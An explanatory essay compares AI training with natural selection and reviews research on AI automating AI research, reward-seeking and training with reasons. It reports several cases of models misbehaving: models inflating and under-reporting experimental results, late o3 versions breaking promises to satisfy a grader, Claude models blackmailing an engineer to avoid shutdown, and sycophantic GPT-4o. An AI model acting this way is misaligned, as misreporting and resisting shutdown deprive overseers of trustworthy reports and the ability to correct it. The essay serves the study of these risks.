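A model does not need to know its own habits to run an experiment like that, just as breeders did not need a theory of heredity. If the fourth grade only requires writing and running code that trains another model, AI systems have reached it. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. It also describes a system from the company Weco in which one agent spent eight days rewriting another's code, and the result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. In both cases people still set the goals, the tests and the budget.

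Models have also improved quickly at training other models. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents handle the later stages of training, scores rose from 9.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026). *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 set the speed record for training a small network to recognise pictures. On the same task, two slightly older models had made mostly marginal changes to a known solution, such as stopping the training a little earlier.

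Inventing a training method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing method and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen it.

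On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement. But its method made training much slower. After correcting for this and excluding gains from other sources, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent. Sol seemed to have achieved even this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Training involves chance, so this makes a useless method look good. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' working notes show that they recognised the problem, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Anyone relying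 on the models' accounts of their own research would therefore have been misled.

The same companies' models have supplied new ideas in mathematics, so they probably didn't fail here because of a general inability to have ideas. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof outright, whereas a training experiment is slow and returns a number that depends partly on luck. Deciding which experiment to run next also takes judgement. One test built around a single published method can't show which of these difficulties mattered most.

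Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models whose training data probably included the human researchers' paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. It searched the code for the method's initials but did not mention the method in its report. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build the method but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 could not match the original result even with the text of the paper, so part of the difficulty was making a known idea work.

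## What the comparison with evolution shows about AI training

If a process that understands nothing could produce intelligence, engineers, who understand a good deal, ought to be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec was arguing this way in the 1970s. He compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, which has two premises:

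1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The first premise shows that intelligence is possible, but the second needs more than that, because evolution might have succeeded only by extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine two kinds of universe. In one, a smooth series of improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. In the other, only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, any intelligent beings that evolve will find that evolution succeeded on their planet, so we can't tell from our existence alone which kind of universe we live in.

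Philosophers disagree about whether that is quite right. Suppose you think it equally likely that intelligence arises on one in ten planets with life or on one in a million, and that there are enough planets for it to arise somewhere either way. On the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. In both cases, all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the odds stay even. On the *self-indication assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. There are 100,000 times as many observers if the rate is one in ten, so the odds in favour of that rate become 100,000 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom note that the self-indication assumption therefore favours easy evolution with almost no need for evidence such as fossils, which some people find hard to accept.

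Better evidence comes from events that didn't have to happen for us to be here. Octopuses open jars and navigate mazes, and their last common ancestor with humans, which lived more than 500 million years ago, was probably wormlike. Evolution therefore got from a very simple nervous system to a problem-solving animal at least twice. Crows like Betty are weaker evidence, because birds and mammals inherited a brain from a common ancestor, and the extinction of the large dinosaurs may have opened the way for clever members of both groups. Neither octopuses nor crows have developed science, so the step from solving problems to doing science could still be the improbable one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but rules out many of the ways this could be true. They think it should raise our confidence in AI somewhat.

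Machines now prove theorems, so nobody needs Chalmers's argument to believe that engineers can build machines that do difficult intellectual work. But we can infer little from their success about how easily intelligence evolves, because they learned from the writings of humans, the only species known to have evolved it.

### What it would cost to run evolution again

One way to support the second premise would be to repeat evolution inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how fast the computer would have to be. They assume about 10²⁵ neurons in all the animals alive at once, roughly a tenth of them in insects, and simulate a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second. Coarser models might take one, and the most detailed take about 10¹⁰. To finish in a year, the simulation would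 have to run a billion times faster than real time. They estimate that this would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second.

The upper figure follows from their assumptions, since 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ is 10⁴⁴. The lower one seems to be a mistake, because one operation per neuron per second gives 10³⁴, a thousand times their figure.

These figures are speeds, but people usually measure a training run by its total number of operations. Over a year, which has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the published range comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

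Developers seldom publish the total computation used to train their largest models, but an upper limit can be estimated from the number of chips and the length of the run. Lambert (2026) reports in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that Reflection AI pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for just under four weeks, and used about 10,500 GB300s for another four weeks of reinforcement learning. At a generous 10¹⁶ useful operations per second per chip, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

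| Computation | Total operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain over 30 years | About 10²⁴ |
| Training Beam | At most about 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Rerunning evolution, published lower figure | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Rerunning evolution, corrected lower figure | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Rerunning evolution, upper figure | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

The figure for the brain uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to do what a brain does. Beam is not the largest model of 2026, but even a training run a hundred times bigger would use only about one eight-billionth of the compute needed for the least demanding rerun of evolution.

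Engineers built machines that can do research mathematics with far less computing power than rerunning evolution would need. Shulman and Bostrom had expected a large reduction, but they could not say whether it would be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. An engineer can leave out the parts of evolution that did not favor intelligence. Much of the selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also often selected against intelligence, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Many animals died too young to benefit from learning.

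Engineers can't be credited with the whole gap in the table between Beam and the lowest estimate, a factor of nearly 10¹², because evolution and culture had already done some of the work. A student can likewise learn Newton's laws in an afternoon without having found a faster way to discover them. Most of what Beam learned in pretraining came from text written by people, whose brains are products of evolution.

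The gap also doesn't show that natural selection is a poor way of learning. Selection was slow to produce mathematicians mainly because it was solving other problems. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) analyse selection with the same mathematics that computer scientists use for learning programs, and check their results against populations of bacteria. They find that, in the long run, selection is as good as any method can be at the basic problem an evolving population faces, and that in complex environments it picks up information more efficiently than comparable processes.

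### Evolution or a single lifetime

Training a large model takes an amount of computation much closer to that of one human life, or a few hundred, than to that of the history of life. The amount of material it trains on is close to neither. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while even the small models Šekrst studied had trained on about four trillion words and pieces of words.

The choice of comparison matters because people draw predictions from it. In 2022 the AI researcher Nate Soares warned of a *sharp left turn*, a point at which an AI's abilities would suddenly extend to almost everything while its good behaviour failed to keep up. His main precedent was human history, in which our ancestors spent millions of years making slightly better stone tools and then built cities and spacecraft within a few thousand years.

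Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, replied in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that this leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Selection changes a genome only once per generation, while a brain learns continuously, for roughly half a billion waking seconds in 25 years. Before there was much culture, nearly all of this learning was lost when a person died, and the next child began again from roughly the same genome. Once people could pass on what they had learned, each generation started where the last one had stopped, and progress sped up enormously even though brains had barely changed.

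Pope argues that gradient descent wastes nothing comparable, because it writes what it learns directly into the weights and keeps it there for the next step. Language models also start with culture, since they train on it. AI training therefore has no store of discarded learning for a new method to save, so the human leap gives us no reason to expect a similar one from AI. Pope did allow that progress could become very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

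Critics answered that he had described only part of what culture did for people. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without having read anything new. AlphaZero could improve like this at chess, but in 2023 language models could not do so in general. If someone found a way to make them do it, their abilities might jump over days, as AlphaZero's had. One reply was that any big enough improvement in method could cause a jump, not just learning from one's own work.

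Another criticism was that benefiting from culture sometimes takes understanding. A cook can follow the long recipe for bitter manioc without understanding it, but science needs at least some people who understand what they are doing. Above some level of ability, a model may suddenly be able to make more use of everything it was trained on, because it can tell good arguments from bad ones and build on them. In that case, models below that level would have a large store of culture that they can't yet fully use.

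AI training has since shifted towards having models learn from their own work. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning now uses more computing than pretraining on balance, much of it spent on letting models attempt problems. Developers run it across about a million training environments, and Beam alone made more than 100 million attempts. Some of what the models produce is new to everyone. This training works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in mathematics and programming. Models did much worse in Epoch AI's test of inventing training methods, where checking is slow and noisy. So far, models have learned to improve from their own work one field at a time, without the single jump that Pope's critics thought possible.

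His claim that nothing goes to waste is also harder to defend now. An agent may learn a lot while working on a problem for days, but its weights don't change during that time. Anything it doesn't write down, and that its developers don't use for further training, is lost when the job ends. Pope's early humans were in a similar position. The agents that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem shared their findings as they worked, which is a simple form of culture, and better ways of sharing could bring large gains.

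Neither evolution nor learning in a brain is the right comparison for every question about AI training. Gradient descent changes one system in many small steps, as learning changes a brain. But a baby's brain starts with structure shaped by natural selection, while a network starts with random weights, so pretraining has to provide some of the structure that our genomes provide. Reinforcement learning also resembles natural selection, because both make a behaviour more common when it succeeds, whatever the reason.

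### Contraception

People who discuss AI training often bring up contraception. Natural selection favoured traits that led our ancestors to leave more descendants. People now understand this, and hundreds of millions use contraception. The average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the 1960s to little more than two. Sperm banks also have trouble finding donors, which would not happen if people wanted above all to spread their genes.

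Selection gave people desires for sex, food, status and the company of children, which used to go together with having descendants. It gave them at most a weak desire for descendants as such, and learning about genetic fitness did not give them a strong one. The worry about AI is that training can likewise produce a system that does well by the training criterion for a long time while pursuing something else, and that the difference may show only when circumstances change.

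Pope thinks the comparison is flawed. When engineers say that a model has failed in new circumstances, they mean that a finished model met situations unlike those in its training. A woman born in 1990, by contrast, grew up in modern surroundings and learned her goals there. In his terms, she and her Stone Age ancestor are two models trained by the same method on different data. It is unsurprising that they want different things, and this is little evidence about whether a single trained model will change its goals after release.

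This answers a claim about sudden failure, but the mismatch between fitness and human desires remains. The better reason for caution about the comparison is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so a desire for it could not have spread. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and rewards before its own reinforcement learning begins. If acting on that knowledge earns a higher score, training can strengthen the habit of doing so. We therefore can't infer from contraception whether a search will produce a mind that aims at its own selection criterion when that mind can think about the criterion from the start.

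The comparison with evolution shows that knowing a criterion is separate from caring about it. A student taking an exam can *know* what the examiner rewards. She can *exploit* this by writing whatever earns marks, even if she thinks it is wrong. Or she can *endorse* the exam's purpose and want to understand the subject whether or not anyone tests her. Someone on the pill can know that evolution selected for reproductive success without exploiting or endorsing that criterion.

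Natural selection can respond to contraception, but slowly. Suppose one person in a hundred carries an inherited trait that leads to 10 per cent more children even where contraceptives are easy to get. That trait would take about 48 generations, or roughly 1,200 years, to spread to half the population. If an engineer notices that a model's behaviour doesn't serve the purpose of its training, she can change the reward the same afternoon.

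### Models that act on what their grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their knowledge of the criterion. In reinforcement learning, the *grader* is the program that scores a model's answers. It usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to serve the developers' purpose. To tell them apart, researchers have to make the model believe that the grader's scoring conflicts with what the developers want.

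Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and style guides, that took a claim for granted, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of loop. They didn't just state the claim in the prompt because a capable model may suspect a test or disbelieve an odd claim. For each comparison, they trained two copies of a model on opposite claims. For example, one copy learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If both copies then write code in the style they learned the grader rewards, they are following the grader's preference over the users'.

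This design needs both halves. In early trials, the researchers taught models only what a single party wanted. When a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, it concluded that the leadership must want that style too. Putting two parties in open conflict removes that ambiguity. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to favour the grader, users or leadership, and it identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

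They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, leadership or the law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so the models had not just become easier to influence in general.

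The researchers tested honesty as well as the harmless choice of quotation marks. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the job while leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
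|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The last column compares odds because percentages have less room to move near 0 and 100. Odds of 87 to 13 are about 68 times as high as odds of 9 to 91. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the late version recalls that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure and reasons that the unit tests will decide its mark. It then makes the promise and breaks it.

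This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit its criterion. However, OpenAI never released the tested versions in that form, and the rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The evidence also doesn't show whether the models endorse the criterion, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as *reward-seeking* if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

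### Why a behaviour spreads in training

Højmark and colleagues expected this result because trying to please the grader earns reward in almost every task. Other researchers are trying to measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

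Training on more kinds of task favours habits that work on all of them over tricks that work on only one. Suppose a model makes a million attempts spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward, while reward-seeking, the habit of predicting what the grader will check, has a million. If the same attempts are spread over 10,000 kinds, the trick has only 100 chances, but reward-seeking still has a million. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate by the end of training if enough variety is added. But reading the instructions carefully also helps on every kind of task, so variety favours it just as much. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over honest effort only where the grader rewards something other than what the task was meant to achieve.

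The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how behaviours will change. For each batch of attempts, its formula is

Δ*θ* = *κη* × *π* × *Ā*.

Here *π* is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, *Ā* is how far those attempts score above average, and *κη* is a constant for the training method. Δ*θ* is the change in the logarithm of the behaviour's weight among its alternatives. If *κη* is 0.1 and a behaviour appears in 20 per cent of attempts with an average advantage of 0.5, the logarithm rises by 0.01 per batch, which increases the weight by about 1 per cent. Reflection AI fitted the constant on one training run and used the same approach to predict how much each part of the reward would improve in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79.

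According to the formula, rarity slows the spread of a behaviour in reinforcement learning far more than it slows the spread of a gene under natural selection. A gene that gives 10 per cent more offspring gains 10 per cent on its rivals in every generation, however rare it is, because each carrier reproduces separately. If it starts out ten times rarer, it needs only about 24 more generations to become equally common. In reinforcement learning, all the attempts adjust one shared set of weights, so a behaviour that seldom appears has little influence on them. With *κη* × *Ā* at 0.1, the formula gives roughly 10,000 batches for a behaviour found in one attempt in 1,000 to become common, and ten times as many for one found in one attempt in 10,000.

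The results of reinforcement learning therefore depend heavily on what the model does at the start. Pretraining on text about graders and rewards may matter more than it seems, because it can make reasoning about them common enough to spread. Developers can use this to find a bad habit and estimate its growth before reinforcement learning starts. In Beam's case, changes to the reward accurately predicted how far misbehaviour would fall.

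Reward is only one of the things a model might aim at. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term "fitness-seekers" for AIs that aim to be selected, in any of several senses. One might want a high score for the whole task, while another might care only about the return on its next action. The two could be hard to tell apart in training, much as wanting sex and wanting descendants were before contraception. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing models by the computations that influence their actions, which training can strengthen or weaken. A model can contain several of these at once, so we may not have to decide what the whole model "really" wants before asking which of them training is strengthening.

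### Training with reasons

If a model can learn which behavior its grader rewards, perhaps it can also learn the reasons for rewarding it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Claude such reasons at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

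Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing temptations very similar to those in the test. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 22 to 15 per cent, a surprisingly small drop given that similarity. They then produced new answers in which the assistant still refused but also discussed the ethics of its choice. Training on the best set of these reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. Since the assistant refused in both sets, the further improvement came from the explanations of its choice.

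A third set of examples looked quite different from the test. In each one, a user asks for advice about an ethical problem, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This set matched the best results with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the answers was crucial, since the rate went back up to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

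Direct practice also made the problem harder to see, because it lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test without reducing it in Anthropic's wider checks. Training on reasons carried over better. OpenAI has reported a similar result for reinforcement learning, where rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour in areas outside the training.

It is less clear whether a model trained in this way endorses the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues considered the danger that it would only memorise and recite the constitution. They found that models which recalled the document better also answered open questions about values better and resorted to blackmail less often, so the training did more than teach recitation. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that behaved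 much better. We would expect a model that had fully adopted the values to give the same answer to both questions.

A reward-seeking model, one that wanted only a high score, would also give good reasons if it believed that graders liked them. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Højmark's method could help detect reward-seeking. Researchers could take a model trained on reasons, teach two copies of it opposite beliefs about the grader, and see whether both still keep their promises.

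### Who sets the criterion

So far, developers have chosen the selection criterion, even when the result surprised them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition would gradually take that choice away from them. Companies would copy whichever systems did best in the market, and natural selection would then favour AIs that were selfish and good at gaining influence. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?*, using Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces to argue that a process becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. They think AI development so far resembles the domestication of wolves, which became dogs because people kept the friendly ones. They expect buyers of AI to prefer obedient and harmless systems, in which case even a ruthless market could select for those traits.

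The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguished in 2026 between a *breeder* scenario and an *ecosystem* scenario. In the first, people decide which systems to copy. In the second, AI systems copy themselves and compete for resources, and whatever spreads best becomes more common, whether or not anyone wants it. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs in the second scenario, feral ones that reproduce without human supervision, could be a grave threat.

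*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a reason to think that the line matters. Organisms have to maintain themselves or die, so selection gave them drives to survive and to compete for resources. A language model produces answers for other people, and Heylighen argues that its goals come from users' prompts, so it has no drive of its own for survival or power. The blackmail scenarios partly support him. Claude had a goal in its instructions and reasoned that it could not serve that goal once shut down. But this also shows that a system can resist being shut down without any inherited drive to live. And the late versions of o3 followed the grader against users' wishes, so not all of a model's aims come from its users.

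Breeders, too, sometimes get traits they didn't select for. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes purely for tameness, and within a few dozen generations many of them behaved like dogs. Some also had floppy ears and patchy coats, although critics point out that the farm foxes he started with may already have carried some of these traits. Bulldog breeders selected for broad heads and narrow hips, and unintentionally produced a breed in which most puppies now have to be born by Caesarean section.

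Customers can also select for something they would reject on reflection. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model flattered people absurdly. The company had added users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward, and concluded that this had probably made the flattery worse. Users who gave a thumbs-up to a pleasant answer acted like Darwin's pigeon keeper, without thinking about how their choices would change the model.

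One scenario can also gradually become the other. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the deployed copies of a model family as a lineage, and people still decide whether it continues. That control is weaker when anyone can download a model's weights, because thousands of strangers can alter the model and share the versions they like. If agents begin to choose which other agents to copy, or pay for their own computers, human preferences will matter less at each step, and there may be no obvious moment when the breeding stops.

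For now, Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication describes AI training better, because people still choose the data and the rewards and can withdraw a model that goes wrong. It is more doubtful that domestication will also make AI safe. A fox can't work out what its breeder is selecting for and act tame until it is released, but a model that knows how its developers select could do something similar. The late versions of o3 had already learned to act on such knowledge.
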